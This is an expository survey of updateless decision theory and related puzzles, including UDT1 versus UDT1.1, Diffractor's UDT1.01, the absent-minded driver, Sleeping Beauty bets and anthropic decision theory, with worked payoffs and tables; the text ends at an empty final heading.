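Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) opens with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes without knowing what day it is, and with indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. It also includes the question of how to decide if all possible worlds exist. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma come at the end, and counterfactual mugging isn't among the ten problems. Dai explained below the list that the interest in these problems was mostly philosophical. It went back at least to a 1997 post about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied, written when Dai had no interest in AI.

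Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to a mailing list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. One suggested topic was what prior or posterior to have over the universe one is in. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, argued that a decision may not need such a posterior, and described an oracle that answers questions in order to achieve some goal. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave that answer. It then gives the answer that best achieves its goal. Dai suggested that a person betting on a coin could do the same, without asking how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

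Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the bettor would still need to know how much weight to give the heads and tails cases. Dai replied that beliefs with no effect on action could be anything, so a theory of what to believe about one's place in the world can't be separated from a theory of choice.

In a 2007 post, later reprinted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai imagines a mad scientist who has uploaded a prisoner's mind to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the prisoner. The prisoner must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess earns financial support for the prisoner's family. Of the 100 copies across the ten possible rolls, 91 are in the world where the die landed on 0. A prisoner who reasons as a random one of these copies would put the probability of 0 at 0.91. Dai would still guess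 that it was not 0, because the prisoner cares about the family's support, and that answer secures it in nine worlds out of ten, regardless of how many copies each world contains.

By 2009, Dai had long been weighing outcomes across all the worlds a decision affects. Dai later thought the 2001 post already contained the essential idea, and recalled considering it too strange for anyone to practise. Dai credited Nesov with the updateless solution to counterfactual mugging, and Nesov said the problem was designed to show where that approach works well. Rayhawk and one other person noticed a similar rule about four months before Nesov posted it, but they didn't write it up, partly because it didn't explain how to reason about programs that refer to each other's outputs.

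Yudkowsky had separately reached the idea of choosing as if one were determining the output of an abstract computation. It was part of a theory he had not yet published, and he did not yet know how to handle counterfactual mugging. Dai reached the same idea through the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If they all exist whatever anyone does, a choice can't bring a world into being, and the only consequences Dai could see for it were logical ones.

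### What the algorithm leaves open

Dai admitted in the discussion that the proposal had "huge gaps". The largest is the mathematical intuition. The algorithm's choice in counterfactual mugging depends on the intuition's judgement that the predictor's software tracks S, and Dai gives no method for reaching such judgements. McAllister's version doesn't even specify how much of the source code of P1, P2 and the other programs is available to the intuition. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide every question of this kind about what other programs do, and Dai accepted that an agent would have to use methods that are sometimes wrong. Assigning probabilities to mathematical facts (logical uncertainty) was also an open problem, and Dai called maximising expected utility over them a temporary placeholder.

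A second gap is in the preferences. People care about things like health and friendship, while U ranks the execution histories of programs. Dai lists translating one into the other faithfully as another major open problem. The translation is even harder in Dai's third example, where the agent has preferences over all of mathematics. Dai nevertheless proposed this as the default setting, arguing that nobody can rule out Tegmark's hypothesis. Nesov complained that UDT fixes some mistakes in the usual theories but leaves the remaining questions to an unspecified preference.

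The rule also doesn't account for how long the agent takes to reach its output. In April 2010 Dai described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent can run for 10^200 steps without penalty. UDT1 does badly here, apparently because it runs for too long, and nothing in the formula would make it stop sooner.

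UDT1 chooses its output for one input at a time. A world program may call S with several inputs, or different programs may call it with different inputs, and the agent then has to use its mathematical intuition to estimate what S returns for the inputs it did not receive. This does no harm in the urn problem, where each prediction is scored separately, but it can lead to worse results when the outputs have to be coordinated. Dai's February 2010 revision, UDT1.1, addresses this by choosing the outputs for all inputs at once.

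## Why choose a whole policy instead of a single act?

In counterfactual mugging, UDT1 can safely consider one input at a time, because the agent has a decision to make only after heads, so choosing an act amounts to choosing a policy. On 19 February 2010, Dai described a problem in which choosing an act is not equivalent to choosing a policy. Until then, Dai had assumed that an agent would arrive at the best policy by choosing the best output for each input, as long as it accounted for the logical links between its outputs.

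### Two copies that must choose differently

A predictor copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

To value output A, the copy that sees 1 has to judge what S(1) = A implies about S(2), the output of the same algorithm on the other number. Dai goes through the two possible answers.

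1. Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies match whatever happens, so both outputs look worthless.
2. Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Now both outputs look equally good, so the copy has to break a tie, and it might as well return A. The copy that sees 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

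Being unsure what the other copy will choose doesn't help either. If each copy thinks the other will choose A with probability *q*, regardless of its own choice, then A is worth $10 × (1 − *q*) and B is worth $10 × *q*. The copies run the same code and face the same problem, so they have no obvious reason to hold different values of *q*. With the same *q*, both choose A if it is below one half and both choose B if it is above.

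People can solve this easily, for instance by agreeing that the lower number takes the earlier letter, and some readers wondered what the difficulty was. Dai replied that he meant the puzzle to test whether an agent could find the answer by considering logical correlation alone, as UDT1 tries to, and never meant it to be hard.

### The UDT1.1 rule

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. It goes through every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might be implementing and works out what would follow from each. It then selects the best mapping and looks up the output for the input it actually received. In McAllister's notation, the agent calculates

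EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every combination of histories E

for each mapping f, takes the mapping f* with the highest result, and returns f*(X) on input X. The mathematical intuition M now takes a whole mapping instead of an input and an output, and gives the probability of E on the supposition that the agent implements that mapping. Since X plays no part in finding f*, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation.

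Dai's game has four mappings.

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

UDT1.1 still has to break a tie between the last two rows, but this tie is harmless. Two copies with the same code break it the same way, so they select the same row, which gives them different options. Under UDT1 the tie was between A and B, so breaking it the same way gave both copies the same option.

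The fix depends on the copies sharing both their code and their preferences. Dai later posed a harder version in which two otherwise identical agents want different things. If they choose differently, the one that chooses D gets 5 and the one that chooses C gets 4. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. Each would rather be the one choosing D, so no single mapping is best for both. Dai had hoped that agents pursuing their own preferences would reach a fair outcome by accounting for logical correlations. The simpler game made Dai doubt this, because correlation had failed to produce a good outcome even for an agent coordinating with itself.

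### A choice between $10 and $20

In another example, from the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ, so the agent needs to make the same choice for both results.

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Ex ante value |
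|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

UDT1.1 selects the bottom row and takes $20, but UDT1 can end up with $10. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent thinks that, whatever it chooses now, it would have chosen $20 on tails with probability *q*. Taking $20 is then worth 20*q* and taking $10 is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), so it takes $10 if *q* is below one third. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent that expects to take $10 will take it, and its expectation will be correct.

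An agent that assumes its two choices always match would take the $20. This assumption seems reasonable when the two inputs are nearly identical, but in Dai's game it makes both options look worthless. UDT1 therefore needs different assumptions about its own outputs in the two problems. UDT1.1 doesn't need any, because each mapping already specifies all the outputs.

### Would a better mathematical intuition be enough?

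McAllister argued that UDT1 could win Dai's game without modification, and constructed a mathematical intuition to prove it. This intuition assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning B when the input is 1, and to the other copy returning A when the input is 2. For the copy that sees 1, the expected joint payoff is therefore $20 from A and nothing from B, so it returns A. By the same reasoning, the copy that sees 2 returns B.

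Nesov called this cheating. The intuition is supposed to derive the consequences of each output from the world program, but McAllister had written them in by hand. Anyone allowed to do that could make the agent choose any act, including the worst one.

McAllister then proposed three conditions that don't specify which outputs win. The intuition must assign certainty to what follows from each output. It must be right about the utility the agent will actually get, and about what would happen if someone altered one of the agent's outputs and left the others alone. McAllister checked every case and found that only the two winning pairs of outputs are consistent with these conditions. If both copies returned A, for example, each copy using an intuition that met the conditions would calculate that switching to B was worth $20, so they would not both return A.

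This works for Dai's game but not for the coin. An agent that takes $10 on both sides can be certain that it will do so, and can correctly believe that it will get $10 and that switching on one side alone would leave it with nothing. It then meets all three conditions but gets half of what it could have had.

Nesov objected instead that nothing in Dai's game favours one winning pair over the other, so the intuition has no grounds for certainty. McAllister thought the agent's builder could add a tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order. Nesov wanted a general method for any game, and suggested that an uncertain intuition might still slightly favour one pair, perhaps enough to decide between them.

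Nesov agreed with McAllister that there should be a solution in which each copy chooses for itself. Two agents with nothing in common could face the same game, and UDT1.1 would not help them because they would have no shared past in which to plan. But Nesov conceded that finding such a solution would require a much better understanding of how agents should reason about consequences, whereas UDT1.1 already handles the case of copies.

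### Proofs instead of probabilities

In 2018, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, distinguished the two versions more sharply by replacing the mathematical intuition with proofs. In his version, UDT1 receives an observation and looks for provable statements of the form "if every instance of me that sees this takes act *a*, I get utility *u*". UDT1.1 looks for similar statements about whole mappings from observations to acts.

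Slepnev used this to argue that the purpose of UDT1.1 is to make more equilibria reachable, rather than to select the best one, as is commonly thought. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The common view seems natural because, if we treat the agent after each observation as a separate player, taking $10 on both sides of the coin is an equilibrium, and so is taking $20 on both sides.

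Two games illustrate the difference. In both, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and each has a button 1 and a button 2.

- **Matching.** If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing.
- **Obeying.** An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they win nothing.

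UDT1 can solve the matching game even though the game has two equilibria. Alice and Bob see the same thing, so UDT1 can prove what follows if every instance presses button 2. The obeying game has only one equilibrium, but UDT1 can't reach it. A player told to press button 1 can't prove that obeying leads to $500, because the payoff also depends on a player who may have received a different instruction. UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "press whichever button I am told to" wins $500.

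Another participant objected that obeying is obviously better unless the player thinks that its own obedience makes the other's less likely. Even then, obeying is never worse. If the other player obeys with probability *a* when this one obeys and *b* when it doesn't, obeying is worth 100 + 400*a* and disobeying is worth 100*b*, so the two are equal only if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A UDT1 agent that works with probabilities should therefore win Slepnev's game, though it can still fail at the coin. Slepnev accepted that the distinction might become less clear once probabilities replaced proofs, but thought that nobody could say how much until someone formalised mathematical intuition.

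### The number of policies

UDT1.1 needs more computing time than UDT1 because it coordinates acts by comparing whole policies. With *k* acts and *n* possible inputs, there are *k*^*n* policies. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations before acting can receive 2^10 = 1,024 different inputs. If it has two acts to choose from, UDT1 compares only those two acts, while UDT1.1 compares 2^1024 policies, or about 10^308. An eleventh observation would square the number of policies.

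In general, no search method can safely skip any policy, because for every policy there is a possible problem that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy and punishes any departure from it. Even describing a problem can take an enormous amount of information. If the environment may respond to the agent's whole policy, the description must give the probability of each next observation for every policy in every situation. With ten yes-or-no observations, that takes more than 10^311 numbers.

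Diffractor (2024) attributes the slow progress on UDT since 2010 to these numbers in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power. Theorists had tried to handle every conceivable way an environment could respond to a policy, and had put all the information about those responses in the prior without explaining where that information came from. Diffractor proposes restricting the problems and then looking for something closer to UDT1.

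### When separate choices are enough

As the medical example showed, an agent can make its choices separately when each one affects a different term of a sum. Diffractor uses a condition of this kind by requiring the quantity to be affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each variable.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient in the medical example accepts treatment after a positive result, and *n* the probability of accepting it after a negative one. The ex ante values in the first table of that example then follow from

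V = 90 + 4.5*p* − 6.5*n*

The patient should raise *p* to 1 and lower *n* to 0, and each decision is right whatever the other one is. With the insurer's surcharge the formula becomes

V = 90 − 2.8*p* − 6.5*n*

which is still affine. Updating fails here, but UDT1 counts the effect on both branches and can find the best policy one act at a time, provided it holds its other outputs fixed. Counterfactual mugging is affine too, since a probability *p* of paying is worth $4,950 × *p*.

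Dai's game is different. If *x* is the probability of returning A on input 1 and *y* the probability of returning A on input 2, each copy's expected payoff in dollars is

V = 10*x* + 10*y* − 20*xy*

The product *xy* causes the trouble. Raising *x* increases the payoff if *y* is below ½ and reduces it if *y* is above ½, so neither copy can choose well without knowing what the other will do. At *x* = *y* = ½ the payoff is $5, and neither copy can improve it alone, although changing both *x* and *y* could double it.

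Diffractor's local affineness applies this condition to observations. An environment is locally affine if, in every situation, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's probabilities of acting. We can then say how much an act in one situation influences what the agent sees in another, regardless of the rest of the policy. Describing such an environment takes far less information, about four million numbers for ten yes-or-no observations and two acts. If the agent has a default policy and considers only small changes to it, a locally affine environment can approximate one that isn't, as a tangent approximates a curve.

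However, local affineness doesn't guarantee that separate choices are best, because expected utility may contain products of probabilities. Diffractor shows this with a game in which the agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The probability that the agent fights and the probability that the monster is unprepared are each affine in *p*, but the chance of fighting and winning is their product, *p*(1 − *p*). The expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = ¼, where it equals 0.5625.

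UDT1.01 therefore aims for a good policy instead of the best one. The agent starts from its beliefs about what it tends to do in each situation. It works out which act would raise expected utility most if it took that act slightly more often, and then takes it. In the monster game, the agent fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it thinks it fights more often than that. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they should settle near one quarter.

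This procedure moves towards a policy that no small change can improve, which may not be the best policy. With the choice between $10 and $20, an agent that expects to choose $20 less than a third of the time on each side moves towards $10, as UDT1 does. Diffractor knowingly gives up this kind of coordination, and hopes that in problems with very many situations there will usually be some direction in which the policy can still improve.

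### Observations that an agent can't plan for

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, as it can with what it sees in its environment. But to choose a policy, the agent first has to calculate things like an act's expected utility or the act's influence on another situation. The results affect what the agent does, so they are also observations of a kind, which Diffractor calls unplanned. The agent could add them to its policy as inputs, but it would then have many more policies to compare, and comparing them would take more calculations, whose results would also be unplanned.

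UDT1.01 judges its response to plannable observations by the effect on all branches, but it uses unplanned results as they arrive. By Diffractor's standard, an agent free to use its latest calculations should never do worse than one that committed to an act in advance and ignored them. Under some strong assumptions, Diffractor derives the related result that mixing a little UDT1.01 into an agent's current methods for choosing acts helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other method.

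The agent's estimates change as it thinks, so it also has to decide which ones to use. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* gives a different answer for each kind of effect.

| Effect of the act | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On its future | Its own present beliefs |
| On its past, through predictions of what it would do | Those of the past self that expected to be affected |
| On other branches | Those of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in |

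In counterfactual mugging, the agent would thus value the tails branch using its beliefs from just before it learned how the coin landed. The reasoning is that later beliefs are better informed, but the agent needs the beliefs of a self that could still have committed and hadn't yet seen the outcome. A fourth term corrects for cases where an earlier self expected the later one to misjudge its options, for instance by overlooking the special force of an early commitment.

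The agent adds these effects together, so an earlier plan doesn't bind it absolutely. If the present stakes are far higher than its past self foresaw, they can outweigh the reasons for keeping to the plan. UDT1.1 doesn't allow this, because it chooses every response at the start.

The same post reduces the information needed further. The agent can ignore how an act affects each other situation and track only how much the act adds to expected utility overall. For example, someone might know that never revealing secrets helps in general without being able to list the occasions when it helps. For ten yes-or-no observations, this reduces the four million numbers to roughly two thousand, though the total still doubles with every further observation.

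Diffractor planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but the index lists only five, the last from April 2024. By then Diffractor had not managed to run UDT1.01 on the beliefs of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved.

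## What should an agent do if it may have copies or may forget?

Most of the problems so far involve a predictor or somebody acting as one. An agent can run into the same trouble without a predictor if it makes the same decision more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. It may have forgotten the earlier occasion, or several copies of it may face the decision separately. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once held.

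### The absent-minded driver

The best-known case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The second exit of the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If the driver passes both exits, the trip ends with a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second one the driver won't remember passing the first.

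Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so a driver who can't randomise should plan to continue. Tossing a coin at each exit does better, with an average of 1.25. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the ex ante value is

V(*p*) = *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit. On this plan the driver passes the first exit two times in three, so for every three visits to the first exit there are two to the second. The probability α of being at the first is therefore 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver choose *p* afresh, to apply from here on. The expected payoff is

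α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

and the best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 3/5. By this calculation the new plan is worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only V(1/3) = 1.

Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, who learns how the coin landed, this driver learns nothing new at the exit. The driver already knew in the bar that an exit would come up, yet rejects the plan after redoing the calculation there.

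In the medical example, we grouped the states of the world by what the patient observed, and each state fell into one group. Here the driver can make the same observation twice in a single trip. The expected number of times the driver sees an exit is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, and 1 divided by 5/3 gives the 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the resemblance to Bayes' formula is "only notational". The driver's choice also enters the payoff of a single trip twice, so V contains *p*².

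### Does the driver control the other exit?

The recommendation of 1/3 depends on two assumptions that are hard to reconcile. The first, used to calculate the belief of 3/5, is that the driver has followed the old plan so far, and the second, used in the formula, is that a change made now will also apply at the next exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view the driver can decide only what to do at the present exit and should treat the choice at the other one as fixed. Suppose it is fixed at 2/3. A driver who continues past the first exit can then expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 at the second. The two acts are worth:

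Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The driver is indifferent, so has no reason to change the plan. If the driver continues with probability *q* at the other exit, then α is 1/(1 + *q*), and the expected payoff from continuing exceeds that from exiting by (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). The numerator is the slope of V at *q*, so the difference is zero exactly at the *q* that maximizes V.

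But indifference is weak support for a plan, because an indifferent driver has no reason to keep to it either. And if the driver can't randomise, the best plan fails the test. A driver who expects to continue at the other exit puts α at 1/2 and prefers to exit, for an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. One who expects to exit there must be at the first exit now and prefers to continue, for a payoff of 4 rather than 0. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* also gives variants with randomisation in which the best plan fails.

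Piccione and Rubinstein reply to several such proposals in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They ask why the driver should believe that a change of mind now is no evidence about a later choice in identical circumstances. They also discuss a suggestion by Joseph Halpern, who assumed that a driver who reconsiders does so at the first exit. That sets α to 1, so the formula gives 2/3. They object that a driver who reviews the plan and keeps it has no reason to rule out being at the second exit.

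If changes do carry over, and the driver's belief has to match what the driver does, the only stable choice is to exit with probability 5/9. The average payoff is then about 1.19, less than under the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that reasonable people could analyse the problem in several ways and that decision theory would not settle which was right.

A smaller oddity remains even for a driver who keeps to the plan, which is worth 4/3 in the bar but seems to be worth 1.6 at an exit. In the bar, the driver would accept 1.5 to call off the trip, but at an exit would refuse the same offer. The estimate rises because trips that reach both exits contain two occasions for making it and so count double. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* accepts this shift but finds no serious dynamic inconsistency, because the shift gives the driver no good reason to abandon the plan.

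### What the updateless driver does

Dai wrote about the case in September 2009, in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The world program calls S at each exit the driver reaches, with a random string as input. S computes that it gets the highest average payoff by returning "exit" for one third of the possible strings, so it does that. It never calculates the probability of being at the first exit.

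Dai asked why Aumann, Hart and Perry hadn't simply told the driver to remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. Their test is more complicated, and in other problems it can also approve inferior plans. Dai guessed that the simple answer might have looked too obvious to publish or too alien for people to follow, and that it ignores a probability that intuitively ought to matter.

Some readers shared that last worry. One tried to restore the probability by letting α vary with *p*, which makes the expected payoff (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*) and the best *p* about 0.53. The same reader then realized that this formula is right for bets offered separately at every exit but wrong here, because it counts a trip past both exits twice when the trip pays only once.

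The wiki entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the two decisions are correlated only because of the driver's poor memory. UDT treats this correlation the same way as the correlation between an agent and its predictor.

### Sleeping Beauty and her bets

How often to count a payoff is also the central question in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. What probability should she assign to heads?

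Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing since. Schwarz agrees, comparing the tails case to one person splitting into two. Thirders answer 1/3, because only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks instead what she should do. At every awakening, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, for a price of £*x*. If her winnings from both days go to a single cause, the policy of buying is worth

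½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. Now suppose she treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average winnings. Buying is then worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, and she should stop at £1/2, as a halfer would. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for the coin.

The highest price Beauty will pay also depends on whom she includes in the average. It is £0.50 if she includes nobody else, £0.57 with one other person and about £0.65 with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Halfers face a similar difficulty, because their probabilities depend on which observers they assume they could have been.

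Philosophers have tried to use Dutch books to settle whether Beauty's probability of heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong replies that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much each awakened Beauty values the others' money, so they can't settle the question on their own.

An agent can also refuse a bet offered once but accept it when it is offered repeatedly, without being inconsistent. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, a car continues past each of two exits with probability 1/2, and a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, a single ticket is worth $25, so the passenger should refuse it. But a forgetful passenger who buys a ticket at every exit the car reaches makes $5 on average, because every winning trip pays two prizes, while losing trips that end at the first exit cost only one ticket.

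### Which beliefs suit which decision theory?

The most Beauty would pay for a coupon after waking depends on her decision theory as well as her belief. Under CDT, she counts only the coupon in front of her. Under EDT, she treats buying as evidence that she also buys on the other day, so on tails she counts two coupons. The table shows these maximum prices, assuming winnings add up. On that assumption, the best policy is to pay up to £0.67.

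| Belief in tails | Highest price under CDT | Highest price under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (halfer) | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 2/3 (thirder) | £0.67 | £0.80 |

A thirder who follows EDT counts the second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. She therefore buys a coupon at £0.75, although the policy of buying at that price loses 12.5p on average. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count the second awakening at all, so she turns down coupons at £0.60, even though buying them would be profitable on average.

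Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalises half of this pattern. In games where the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each decision, thirders who use CDT always maximise the ex ante payoff, but halfers who use CDT sometimes don't. In the forgetful passenger's game, which is of this kind, a thirder assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, values the ticket at 2/3 × $25 + 1/3 × $50 = $33.33, and rightly buys it.

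Halfers who use EDT can still choose badly, because a choice may be evidence about decisions made on different information. Suppose Beauty wakes only in a red room, only in a blue room, or once in each, with equal probability, and forgets any earlier awakening. Choosing Left pays 3 if she wakes once, and choosing Right pays 2 each time if she wakes twice. Always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 1.33.

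On waking in the red room, she rules out the case with only a blue room and gives the other two cases probability ½ each. If she assumes she would choose the same in either room, Right seems worth ½ × 4 = 2 and Left ½ × 3 = 1.5, so she chooses Right. Her calculation leaves out the blue-only case, in which the same reasoning costs her 3. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) exploits such correlations between choices.

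In *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer examined the pairings for any single agent with imperfect recall and found two that never give the agent a reason to depart from an ex ante optimal policy. One combines CDT with generalised thirding, in which the probability of being at a given point is proportional to how often the agent expects to be there. The other combines EDT with a generalised form of halving, provided the agent treats its choice as evidence only about decisions made on the same information.

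Under either pairing, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Under the first, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6. Under the second, the driver puts the probability of being at the first exit at 2/3 and assumes that any change applies to both exits. The expected payoff is then V(*p*), so *p* = 2/3 is still the best choice. But worse policies can also pass this test under either pairing, so passing it doesn't show that a policy is the best one.

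*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that such results shouldn't influence what Beauty believes. It defends the combination that leads Beauty to overpay for the coupon, on the grounds that beliefs about one's place in the world need their own justification and shouldn't depend on which decision theory they work well with.

### Twenty copies and ten donors

In *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky used copies to argue against updating on this kind of evidence. An experimenter puts 18 copies of an agent in green rooms and 2 in red rooms if an unknown binary digit of π is 1, and reverses the numbers if it is 0. The experimenter then asks the copies in green rooms whether to give each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and does so only if all those asked say yes. The agent cares equally about all its copies.

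A copy that finds itself in a green room and updates puts the probability that the digit is 1 at 90%. Saying yes then seems worth

0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60

Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to modify itself would stop updating on such evidence. The conflict doesn't depend on altruism. Suppose the copies care only about paperclips, and saying yes creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if the digit is 0. Saying yes then seems worth +0.6 paperclips after updating and −1 before.

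The LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh replied in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* that the problem doesn't need copies. Twenty ordinary people who each draw a marble from one of two buckets face the same problem. The post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simpler version.

Ten people want to raise money for charity. Someone flips a coin, then randomly picks one of them as a decider if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each person learns only their own role, and each decider says yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

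Beforehand, a policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, so the group should plan to say no. But someone who learns they are a decider should put the probability of tails at 90%, which makes yes seem worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910.

The two figures fit together once we include what happens when the same person is not a decider.

| This person's role | Deciders all say yes | Deciders all say no |
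|---|---|---|
| Decider (probability ½) | $910 | $700 |
| Not a decider (probability ½) | $190 | $700 |
| Average | $550 | $700 |

Updating removes the second row. That would be harmless if the row didn't depend on this person's choice, but it does, because the other people reason in the same way. A policy of saying yes therefore costs the charity $510 whenever this person has no say. Separability fails here much as it does in counterfactual mugging, with like-minded colleagues in place of the predictor.

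The 90% figure is correct. Suppose an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random, learns that person's role, and answers for the whole group. The outsider should say yes after finding a decider and no otherwise, which averages (910 + 700)/2 = $805. The outsider answers whichever role they find, whereas the person in the room answers only if they are a decider.

The $910 also depends on each decider taking credit for the whole donation. On tails, nine people each count the same $1,000. If each counts only an equal share, yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so the conflict disappears. These values are one fifth of $550 and $700 because there are five deciders on average. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that responsibility might be divided this way. In the green rooms problem, dividing it changes +$5.60 to −$2,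 which agrees with the plan. Yudkowsky disliked the idea but had no better one that kept the update.

A decider can also avoid the mistake by treating the other answers as fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry treat the other exit. If the others will say no, yes is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, and the decider keeps to the plan. But if the others will say yes, yes is worth $910 and no is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70. So overcounting explains why a decider would abandon the good plan, but a group that expects everyone to say yes needs the kind of coordination that UDT1.1 provides to get back to it.

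### Anthropic decision theory

An agent using Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) makes these choices without assigning any probability to being a particular copy. It uses the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, and counts the results of all the decisions linked to its own.

For identical copies that share a goal, Armstrong needs two principles. The first is that an agent can commit its future selves to a decision, as long as they remember the commitment and have the same preferences. Beauty can therefore settle her price on Sunday. The second is that a problem's history doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and outcomes are the same. This covers copies that somebody creates after the coin toss, with no Sunday self to plan for them. (Selfish copies need a further principle.)

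To extend the theory to agents that aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, two copies reason identically from any belief they share, so the belief that they will decide alike comes true and the belief that they will decide differently does not. An ADT agent adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given those linkings.

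For example, suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it 5p more. The two Beauties are no longer identical, but they can still adopt a linking under which they make the same decision at any price below £0.67 or above £0.72. Using CDT amounts to adopting a different linking, under which they decide independently.

Armstrong describes ADT as the version of UDT for problems of this kind. An agent using ADT says no in the green rooms, where saying yes is worth −$20, and also says no to the $550. Like UDT1.1, ADT is incomplete when agents want different things, since they may disagree about who should get more of the gains. Armstrong assumes they have an agreed way of dividing them.

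### How hard is it to find the best plan?

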